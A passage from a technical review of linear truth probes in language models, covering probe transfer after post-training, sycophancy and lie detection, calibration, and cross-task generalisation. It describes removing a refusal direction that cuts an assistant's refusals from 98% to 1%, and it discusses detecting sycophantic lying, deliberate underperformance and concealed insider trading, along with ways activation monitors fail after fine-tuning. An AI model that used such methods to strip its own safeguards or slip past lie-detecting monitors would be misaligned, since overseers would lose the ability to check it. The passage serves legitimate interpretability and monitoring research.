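6. Fit both mass-mean and logistic probes, with and without dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training data. Run the random-weights control on each architecture.

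7. Repeat the procedure with at least five random seeds, changing the data split each time. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole facts, since the plain and negated versions of one fact aren't independent. For the difference between two models, use the same resampled facts for both.

8. Report the AUROC and its interval for every topic instead of counting the topics above 0.5.

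## Moving a probe from a base model to its post-trained version

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of answers that raters preferred relative to the alternatives. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each stage starts from the existing weights and keeps the same layers, so a probe trained on the base model might work on the post-trained one without retraining.

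Two studies seem to disagree about how likely a probe is to keep working after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training barely changes the truth directions for simple facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying, in which it changes its answer to agree with the user, away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood.

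### Simple facts in Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version post-trained only with SFT on the open Tülu 3 dataset. They fitted mass-mean probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth, using layer 12 and the last token of each statement. The truth directions of the three models had high cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

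| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
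| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the base probe beat the model's own probe on three topics and lost on three, with no difference larger than 3.8 points. On Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its Instruct version, the base probe did between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better.

The base probe was also 15 points more accurate on city statements in the Instruct model than in the base model. A shift in all the activations could have raised the accuracy without the Instruct model separating true statements from false ones any better, because the classifier, σ(w·x), has no bias term and its threshold is therefore fixed at w·x = 0.

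The direction also kept its effect on the model's output. Du and colleagues added it to the activations at layers 8 to 12 and recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they measured the effect as

(D after − D before) / (1 − D before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means complete confidence in the falsehood. If D rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. They used a matching formula for true statements. On the Instruct model, the base direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, and the model's own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88.

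Transfer may be less reliable from a post-trained model to its base model. When Du and colleagues copied activations for a true statement from the base model into a post-trained model's run on a false one, the post-trained model's verdict almost always changed as expected. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model can't use.

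One exception is a Mistral SFT model, which performed no better than random guessing in the probe experiment. Du and colleagues left it out, so the Mistral result rests on a single post-trained model.

It is also unclear whether the direction that survived post-training is purely a truth direction. All six topics in the table use plain statements, and Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent truth directions equally strong at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. A mass-mean probe fitted there will contain both. Post-training may have preserved both, including the polarity-dependent direction, which fails on negated statements. Bao and colleagues' negation tests also suggest this, since three of their four base models passed the same number of topics as their post-trained versions.

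### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with refusal. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then either removed this direction from the model's activations or added it to them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding the model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them. The base and post-trained refusal directions had very low cosine similarity.

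The contrast with truth is less clean than it looks from these numbers, because the base model's refusal direction sometimes still affected refusals. Adding it made the SFT version of Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests. In the small Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. Some of the difference in direction may also come from token choice, because Du and colleagues picked the most effective token for each Llama model, which was the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the Instruct model.

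These experiments tested whether the base direction could control refusals. A direction that loses that control can still separate harmful from harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested for this separation by training logistic probes on four base models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" The study then applied each probe, without retraining, to the developer's instruction-tuned model and to a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means SFT on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

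The direction between the class averages rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

A frozen probe still relies on the same confounders when it is applied to the post-trained model. On a separate prompt set, Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A stable score after post-training is therefore not evidence that the probe detects the intended property.

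### Answers changed to please a user

To build their sycophancy dataset, Ying and colleagues first asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then repeated each question, adding an invented biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the answer the user believed to be correct. An example counts as a sycophantic lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. The matching honest example has the same biography and question, but the user's answer is the one the model gave originally. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

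Ying and colleagues trained separate logistic probes for each base and chat model on four ordinary kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims and facts about fictional worlds. They then tested each probe on its model's sycophancy examples. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Probes trained on sycophancy examples also transferred worse to the ordinary statements in the chat versions, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern.

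The evidence from Qwen is weaker because the loss of alignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B appeared only when Ying and colleagues increased the penalty on large probe weights from 0.0001 to 1. A heavier penalty moves a logistic probe towards the mass-mean direction and away from subtle, low-variance features, so the Qwen chat models may still have a shared signal that a lightly penalised probe can find. Either way, the size of the effect depends on the fitting method as well as on post-training.

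### How both results can hold

Du and colleagues gave the models prewritten statements. The sycophancy examples are answers a model gave under pressure from a user, and whether they count as lies depends on that model's earlier answer. Post-training can change how a model represents its own concessions without changing how it represents "Paris is in France".

The two studies also made different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared the direction that separates true from false factual statements in the base model with the same direction in the post-trained model. Ying and colleagues compared that direction with the one that separates honest from sycophantic answers, within each model. Both results would follow if post-training moved the sycophancy direction but left the factual one in place.

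Even a small movement is enough. Suppose the averages of two classes are d standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. A probe at an angle θ to the line between the averages has

AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table takes d = 3 and shows what a 10-degree rotation does to a probe for facts. The angles are invented to match the Llama-70B results.

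| Test | Angle before | AUROC before | Angle after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0° | 0.983 | 10° | 0.982 |
| Sycophantic answers | 72° | 0.74 | 82° | 0.62 |

The rotation hardly changes the cosine near 0 degrees, so the probe seems unaffected on facts, but near 90 degrees the same rotation removes about half of the remaining signal. Testing the probe on facts therefore can't show whether it has lost its weak ability to detect sycophancy. The calculation also shows that t itself could have rotated, by an amount too small to detect from Du and colleagues' accuracy figures.

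The drop could also occur because a professor's opinion changes the chat model's estimate of the right answer. The model's new answer would then be a mistake rather than a lie, and a high score from a truth probe would correctly reflect the model's view. Ying and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only questions on which the model was originally confident or, in a second version, originally correct. Llama-70B changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. But a model that was confident before it saw the user's opinion could still have been persuaded by it.

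Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector. Ying and colleagues recommend training on sycophancy examples, and a probe trained on all their datasets detected sycophantic lies in the chat model.

### Refitted probes at successive checkpoints

Open models let researchers measure the same signal after each stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used OLMo-3, whose developers released intermediate versions. The statements they used come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". Wu and Wei refitted a logistic probe at each checkpoint. The table gives each probe's AUROC when trained on a million labels.

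| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.904 | 0.938 |

Post-training helped, but much less than pretraining. All of the gain from post-training came during SFT, and the SFT, DPO and final versions were within 0.002 of one another.

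Post-training made a bigger difference with only 1,000 labels, raising the AUROC from 0.79 to between 0.84 and 0.86 for the 7B model and from 0.85 to about 0.90 for the 32B model. With this many labels, the post-trained 7B model did about as well as the 32B base model. Most truth-probe studies use hundreds or a few thousand examples, so researchers who compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one may mistake this faster learning for a large difference in what the models represent.

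In Qwen2.5, the Instruct model's probe error (1 minus AUROC) was 13% to 40% lower than the base model's at all seven sizes. But the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B had an AUROC of 0.964, slightly below the 0.968 that Wu and Wei predicted for its base model from the trend across sizes. Some of the gains may come from the prompt format, because Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's turn in a chat, which a post-trained model has seen far more often than a base model has.

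*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found a similar jump at SFT in OLMo-2-7B, although its probes predicted which task a prompt had assigned to which item, not truth. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off. The model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials at the same stage, so the information became easier to decode as the model got better at using it. Further reinforcement learning can weaken a probe, and a frozen probe may lose more accuracy than a refitted one.

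A higher score after fine-tuning can also be misleading. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training five models to give wrong answers raised the AUROC of refitted probes by 0.162 to 0.275. According to the paper, the probes may have detected a trace of the fine-tuning itself. A probe could then score well by recognising the behaviour the model had just learned.

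Probes for properties other than truth have mixed results when moved from a base model to its post-trained version without retraining. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) tested probes for attributes of people and countries that instruction-tuned models may refuse to discuss. Base-model probes often did as well as probes trained on the instruction-tuned model, but some did much worse, especially for political figures and invented names. The instruction-tuned model's own probes also did badly in many of these cases, which suggests that the signal was weak rather than that its direction had changed.

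### Confidence after post-training

Post-training often makes a model overconfident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the accuracy in each group. If a model gives all its answers a probability of 95% and gets 70% of them right, the error is 0.25.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that this error rose after post-training, from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. On 22,267 factual questions, the base models gave low probabilities to nearly all their wrong answers and made only 38 to 104 errors with high confidence. The post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

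The reward used in reinforcement learning may partly explain the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises evidence that reward models, which score answers during this training, often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Base models can also be poorly calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning, and reinforcement learning then made the models more overconfident.

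The kind of fine-tuning also matters. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT on the model's own correct answers gave an average calibration error of only 0.034, and the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.809 after reinforcement learning.

Du and colleagues tested whether post-training causes overconfidence by altering entropy neurons, and found these neurons largely unchanged. Entropy neurons are units in the last feed-forward layer that have large weights but barely affect which token ranks highest. Like a temperature setting, they make the whole distribution over tokens sharper or flatter. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, between 8 and 10 of the top 10 entropy neurons were the same in the base model and its post-trained version, and their weights were very similar.

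Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons don't explain the difference, but their test compared only the neurons' weights. The result rules out a change in those weights, but the neurons could still respond more or less strongly after post-training because earlier layers send them different inputs.

A probe can still work on a model that post-training has made overconfident. If post-training raises the probabilities of two answers from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.96 and 0.98, calibration gets much worse, but the answers keep the same ranking. The hidden states may also keep information that the output probabilities have lost. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a post-trained model's hidden states to recover calibrated confidence, with the base model as a reference.

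Post-training can change a model's confidence, which affects how a researcher should train and judge a probe. A post-trained model that repeats one answer with near certainty produces few examples of high semantic entropy, so entropy labels from the base model no longer apply. If the output probabilities become worse at ranking answers, a correctness probe will outperform them by a wider margin even if the probe has not improved.

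### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers in a long chain of thought before they give a final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations show which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split each chain wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and used another model to extract and grade the answer in each piece. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the final token of each piece. The probe was a small neural network, but for many combinations of model and dataset the best version had no hidden layer, which made it linear.

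The experiments covered five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as well as QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, and the probe for the distilled Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The table shows how well probes for the distilled Llama-8B transferred between mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic).

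| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles, did better on every mathematics dataset than on KnowLogic itself. The puzzles may be harder to judge, in which case a low score on KnowLogic is weak evidence about transfer.

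Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. It did much worse than the distilled model's probe, even when both probes predicted only whether the final answer was right. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens a model's representation of correctness. The two models share a base, so the comparison is fairer than most.

Other explanations remain, because each model wrote its own solutions. A long chain of reasoning contains checks, repeated results and expressions of doubt, and a probe may detect these visible signs. The models also fail on different problems, and the probes may mainly detect difficulty, as Bulut found for a distilled Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues' data include several answers to the same problem, so the within-question comparison could be made with them.

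The probe was already 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, and 79% accurate at the end. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without making the answers less accurate. So the probe is useful in practice even if it works partly by detecting difficulty.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) later tested probes on much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The probes combined activations across tokens, using learned weights, to predict which of four options the model would choose. Probes trained on MMLU questions were 67.8% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Further training on 19 GPQA questions changed these figures by at most 0.2 points. Because the model's answer may be wrong, a probe that predicts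 it can't replace a correctness probe.

### Frozen first, then refitted

1. Save everything that belongs to the base probe: its weights, layer, token position, cut-off and any averages and standard deviations that it uses to rescale activations. Start with the same layer in the post-trained model. Ying and colleagues found that the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model they tested.

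2. Run the frozen probe on identical text in both models, without chat markers. Then add the chat format that the post-trained model will have in use. If the score falls only at the second step, the format is responsible and not the new weights.

3. Include negated statements and answers that the model changed under pressure from a user, as well as plain facts. For answer correctness or uncertainty, collect and label new answers from the post-trained model.

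4. Refit the probe on the post-trained model, with as many labels as the base probe had, and score both probes on the same held-out examples. Jayabahu notes that frozen and refitted scores from different test examples are not a paired comparison.

5. Read the two AUROCs together, separately for each kind of test example:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
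| High | About the same | The old direction still works, along with any confounder it contains | Keep the frozen probe and check its cut-off |
| High | Lower | The refitted probe has too few or noisier labels | Keep the frozen probe or add labels |
| Near 0.5 | High | The signal lies along a different direction | Use the refitted probe |
| Well below 0.5 | High | The probe follows a property that now disagrees with the label | Refit on examples that separate the two, and don't just reverse the sign |
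| Low | Low | The signal is weak or absent at this layer, or the labels are poor | Check the labels and the model's own accuracy, then repeat the layer sweep |

6. Repeat the frozen test after every further round of fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing weights at lower precision left frozen probes largely intact, while fine-tuning that changed only a small set of parameters often made them unreliable. The signal usually survived, but the old direction no longer matched it. Realigning the new activations with the old ones sometimes repaired the probe without new labels, so this is worth trying before a full refit.

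## Testing the probe on new subjects and question types

Held-out examples from a probe's own dataset have the same confounders as its training examples, so a high score on them can't show whether the probe detects truth or a confounder. On a new subject or question type, a confounder often stops correlating with the labels in the same way, as happened with negated statements in the two-feature calculation.

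Real models also differ in ways that in-domain scores don't show. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for correctness probes on TruthfulQA, across 11 models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. Probes trained on a single dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* transferred correctness probes between three question sets and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B beat this baseline by 18.9 points within a question set and by 15.2 points after transfer. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B fell below the baseline after transfer, although Gemma's had done well within each set. Some of that loss may come from a misplaced cut-off, which would lower accuracy, the measure the study used, but not AUROC. The paper suggests that Llama's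 advantage comes from a stage of Meta's post-training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would get wrong, but it did not test this by changing the training.

Researchers disagree about why transfer fails. The training data may be too narrow to reveal a truth direction that the model has, or the model may have no common direction.

### Training on more than forty datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, blamed narrow training data for probes' failures on new datasets. Working mainly with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, they trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave 80% on TruthfulQA and 57% on the other datasets, so a more flexible classifier did not solve the problem.

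They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and kept three tasks out of training: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. A probe trained on the other tasks was about 70% accurate on these three, 14 percentage points better than the single-dataset probe. Around ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each.

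None of the test tasks appeared in training, so this is good evidence that something general transferred, though it may not all have been truth. For many of the datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers while the true ones came from the original data, so a probe could gain some accuracy on a new task by recognising machine-written text. The probe is also wrong three times in ten, so a large part of the signal could still be specific to each task.

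### Separate directions for separate tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded that no common direction exists. They trained logistic probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they found similar patterns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on trivia had also failed on GSM8K in the comparison of model sizes.

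Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. Most pairs of sparse probes shared fewer than 15% of their remaining coordinates. This is only weak evidence that the probes rely on different signals, because when two coordinates carry nearly the same signal, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the data can determine which it keeps. Two probes could therefore share no coordinates and still give nearly identical scores. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that sparse probes on Gemma 3 4B transferred between all pairs of three question-answering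 datasets, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, although the sets of neurons they used overlapped only partly.

The strongest evidence from Azizian and colleagues comes from leaving out one task at a time. A probe trained on the other six tasks did much worse on the left-out task than a probe trained on that task. They also used labels from the left-out task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, but it did not match the task's own probe. Sixteen small neural networks, with a gate that chose among them for each input, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

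Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reached a similar conclusion from ten datasets and four Mistral and Llama models. They read activations at the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, reading there instead of at the last generated token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

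Most of these improved probes scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but they rarely beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. They clearly beat it only when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. Apparent transfer between unrelated tasks may therefore reflect the model's general uncertainty, which can be measured without a probe.

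Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.2 would appear as 0.8. Like the scoring of CCS, this hides inversions. It suits their question of whether a direction carries any information about correctness on a new task, but it overstates how well the probe would work for someone without labels.

Later studies support the link between task similarity and transfer, but probes can transfer poorly even between datasets for the same task. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers on five models and found a mean AUROC of 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. The classifiers transferred partly between law and science, but scored below chance on some other pairs. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported claims in one collection of texts and tested them on another. The probes transferred well on question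 answering, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 across four models, but reached only 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation, although both collections contain summaries.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argued that both sides are partly right, because a model can have directions that work everywhere, directions that work for some kinds of truth, and directions that work for only one. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

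- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story
- ethical, with statements that an action is or isn't wrong

The first four sets have about 1,200 examples each, and the ethical set has 4,000. For the first four, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made false versions in several ways, including adding "not", changing a number and swapping a name, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning just one of these changes.

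Ying and colleagues added two datasets in which lying differs from stating a falsehood. In the sycophancy set, taken from the comparison of base and chat models, the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. In the set they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement breaks that instruction, so they labelled it as the lie. They also tested three existing datasets of dishonest behaviour, covering concealed insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

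The main experiments used logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 33, with activations averaged over the model's reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophancy and expectation-inverted sets. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This would be expected if it had partly learned factual truth with the sign reversed, since true statements were labeled as lies in its training data.

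A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues took this as proof that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset fails to find them. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

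### What joint training can prove

Joint training can succeed even when the tasks share nothing. Suppose that truth moves the activations along a different direction in each of k tasks, that these directions are perpendicular, and that the averages of true and false examples are 3 standard deviations apart, with equal noise everywhere. The joint probe adds up the k directions, so the cosine of its angle to each one is 1/√k. The formula for a rotated probe then gives

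AUROC = Φ(3 / √(2k)).

| Probe | AUROC on each task |
|---|---|
| Trained on that task alone | 0.98 |
| Trained on two tasks, including that one | 0.93 |
| Trained on seven tasks, including that one | 0.79 |
| Trained only on other tasks | 0.50 |

If activations within a given task vary little along the other tasks' directions, the joint probe loses even less. A good joint score therefore shows that one weighted sum can work on all the training tasks, but not that it will work on a new one. Testing that requires leaving the test task out of training, as Liu and colleagues did.

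Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a truth direction. Ying and colleagues count any direction that separates the labels, so a sum of unrelated directions can qualify. Azizian and colleagues want the probes for different tasks to resemble each other. They found that adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as joint training, and argued that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But directions that point a similar way would reinforce each other, so this result doesn't show that the directions are perpendicular.

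There is good evidence by the stricter test that Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth share a direction, because the probes for these kinds transferred without being trained on one another's data. The evidence for a shared direction that also covers sycophancy is much weaker, because only a probe trained on sycophancy examples succeeded there.

### Removing directions one at a time

To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed what a probe had found. They trained a probe on all domains and deleted its direction w from every activation,

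x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w,

and then trained a new probe on what remained. Five rounds gave five perpendicular directions that worked across all domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

They then removed three directions shared by the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets, and six more shared by all but the logical set. Probes trained on what remained in a single domain were still accurate in that domain but close to chance elsewhere, so part of the signal in each domain doesn't transfer.

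A confounder could also produce a direction that works in only one dataset. The method can't distinguish a special representation of fictional truth from a quirk in how Gemini wrote false claims about fiction.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a chosen label. After they erased one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own data. These probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. Some directions are therefore shared by several kinds of truth but not by all.

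Steering provides some evidence that the specific directions are more than artefacts. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, these changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, so both effects are small. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

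The test favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual datasets and the test questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Even so, the result fits a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise, which is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and the model uses only the specific ones. The sum could be useful for detection even if the model doesn't use it.

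### Why a low cosine can mislead

Azizian and colleagues' similarity results use ordinary cosine similarity, which weights every coordinate equally. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes may differ in thousands of directions along which activations barely vary, which lowers their cosine similarity with little effect on their scores.

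The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by its variance in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8,

so they seem to be nearly opposite. Now suppose that the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is

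(100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) = 0.998.

The first coordinate typically moves each score by 10 and the second by only 0.3, so the probes rank almost all examples in the same order. The reverse can also happen if the variances are swapped, as with the probes (3, 1) and (3, −1), which then have an ordinary cosine of 0.8 but a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.998.

Ying and colleagues tested how well the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine predict the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and ranged from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

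The close fit is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probes trained on the test domain were almost perfect there, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right. Computing the cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and those labels are enough to measure the transfer AUROC directly. The cosine is therefore mainly useful for checking whether two probes that look different also behave differently.

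A low cosine between two probes therefore does not prove that the model has separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues' transfer failures don't depend on the cosine, so they still need explaining. But they measured answer correctness, and its confounders, such as difficulty, change from trivia to arithmetic. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth using prepared statements with fixed labels, and this simpler target may partly explain why they found better transfer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that some of the correctness signal comes from the flow of information between question and answer, and some from the generated answer alone, which could also explain why there would be several correctness directions.

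### Unfamiliar wording

Changing the wording can weaken a probe even when the subject stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, using the word order of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each rewritten set, so the experiment measures whether true and false statements can still be separated, not whether a probe trained on the original statements transfers.

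They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity,

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)],

which is high when the model finds the N tokens uᵢ improbable. They fitted a line to the AUROC as average perplexity rose. A slope of 0 means that unfamiliar wording does no harm, and a steeper negative slope means that separability falls faster. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a small neural network as the probe. True-False is the collection of simple statements by Azaria and Mitchell.

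| Dataset | Slope |
|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.47 |
| True-False | −0.43 |

A linear probe on True-False had the same slope of −0.43, so the decline wasn't limited to neural-network probes. Asking the model whether each statement was true gave a slope of −0.64. Among ten models from four families, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the steepest slope at −1.53, and Gemma-3 4B had the flattest at −0.07. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a slope standardised within a single fit can't be below −1. The slopes must be on some wider scale, so their order is more informative than their size.

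The 70B model's position is surprising because truth probes usually do better on larger models. It may represent ordinary sentences more clearly, but with a representation that deteriorates faster when the wording becomes strange. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the decline, because separability fell about as fast on the MMLU questions that the 8B model answered correctly as on the full set.

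Negation was an exception and barely affected the new probes. This supports the view that failures on negated statements come from what the old probe learned rather than from missing information. Translation, by contrast, reduced separability even though perplexity hardly rose, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a new text.

### Code in a new language or benchmark

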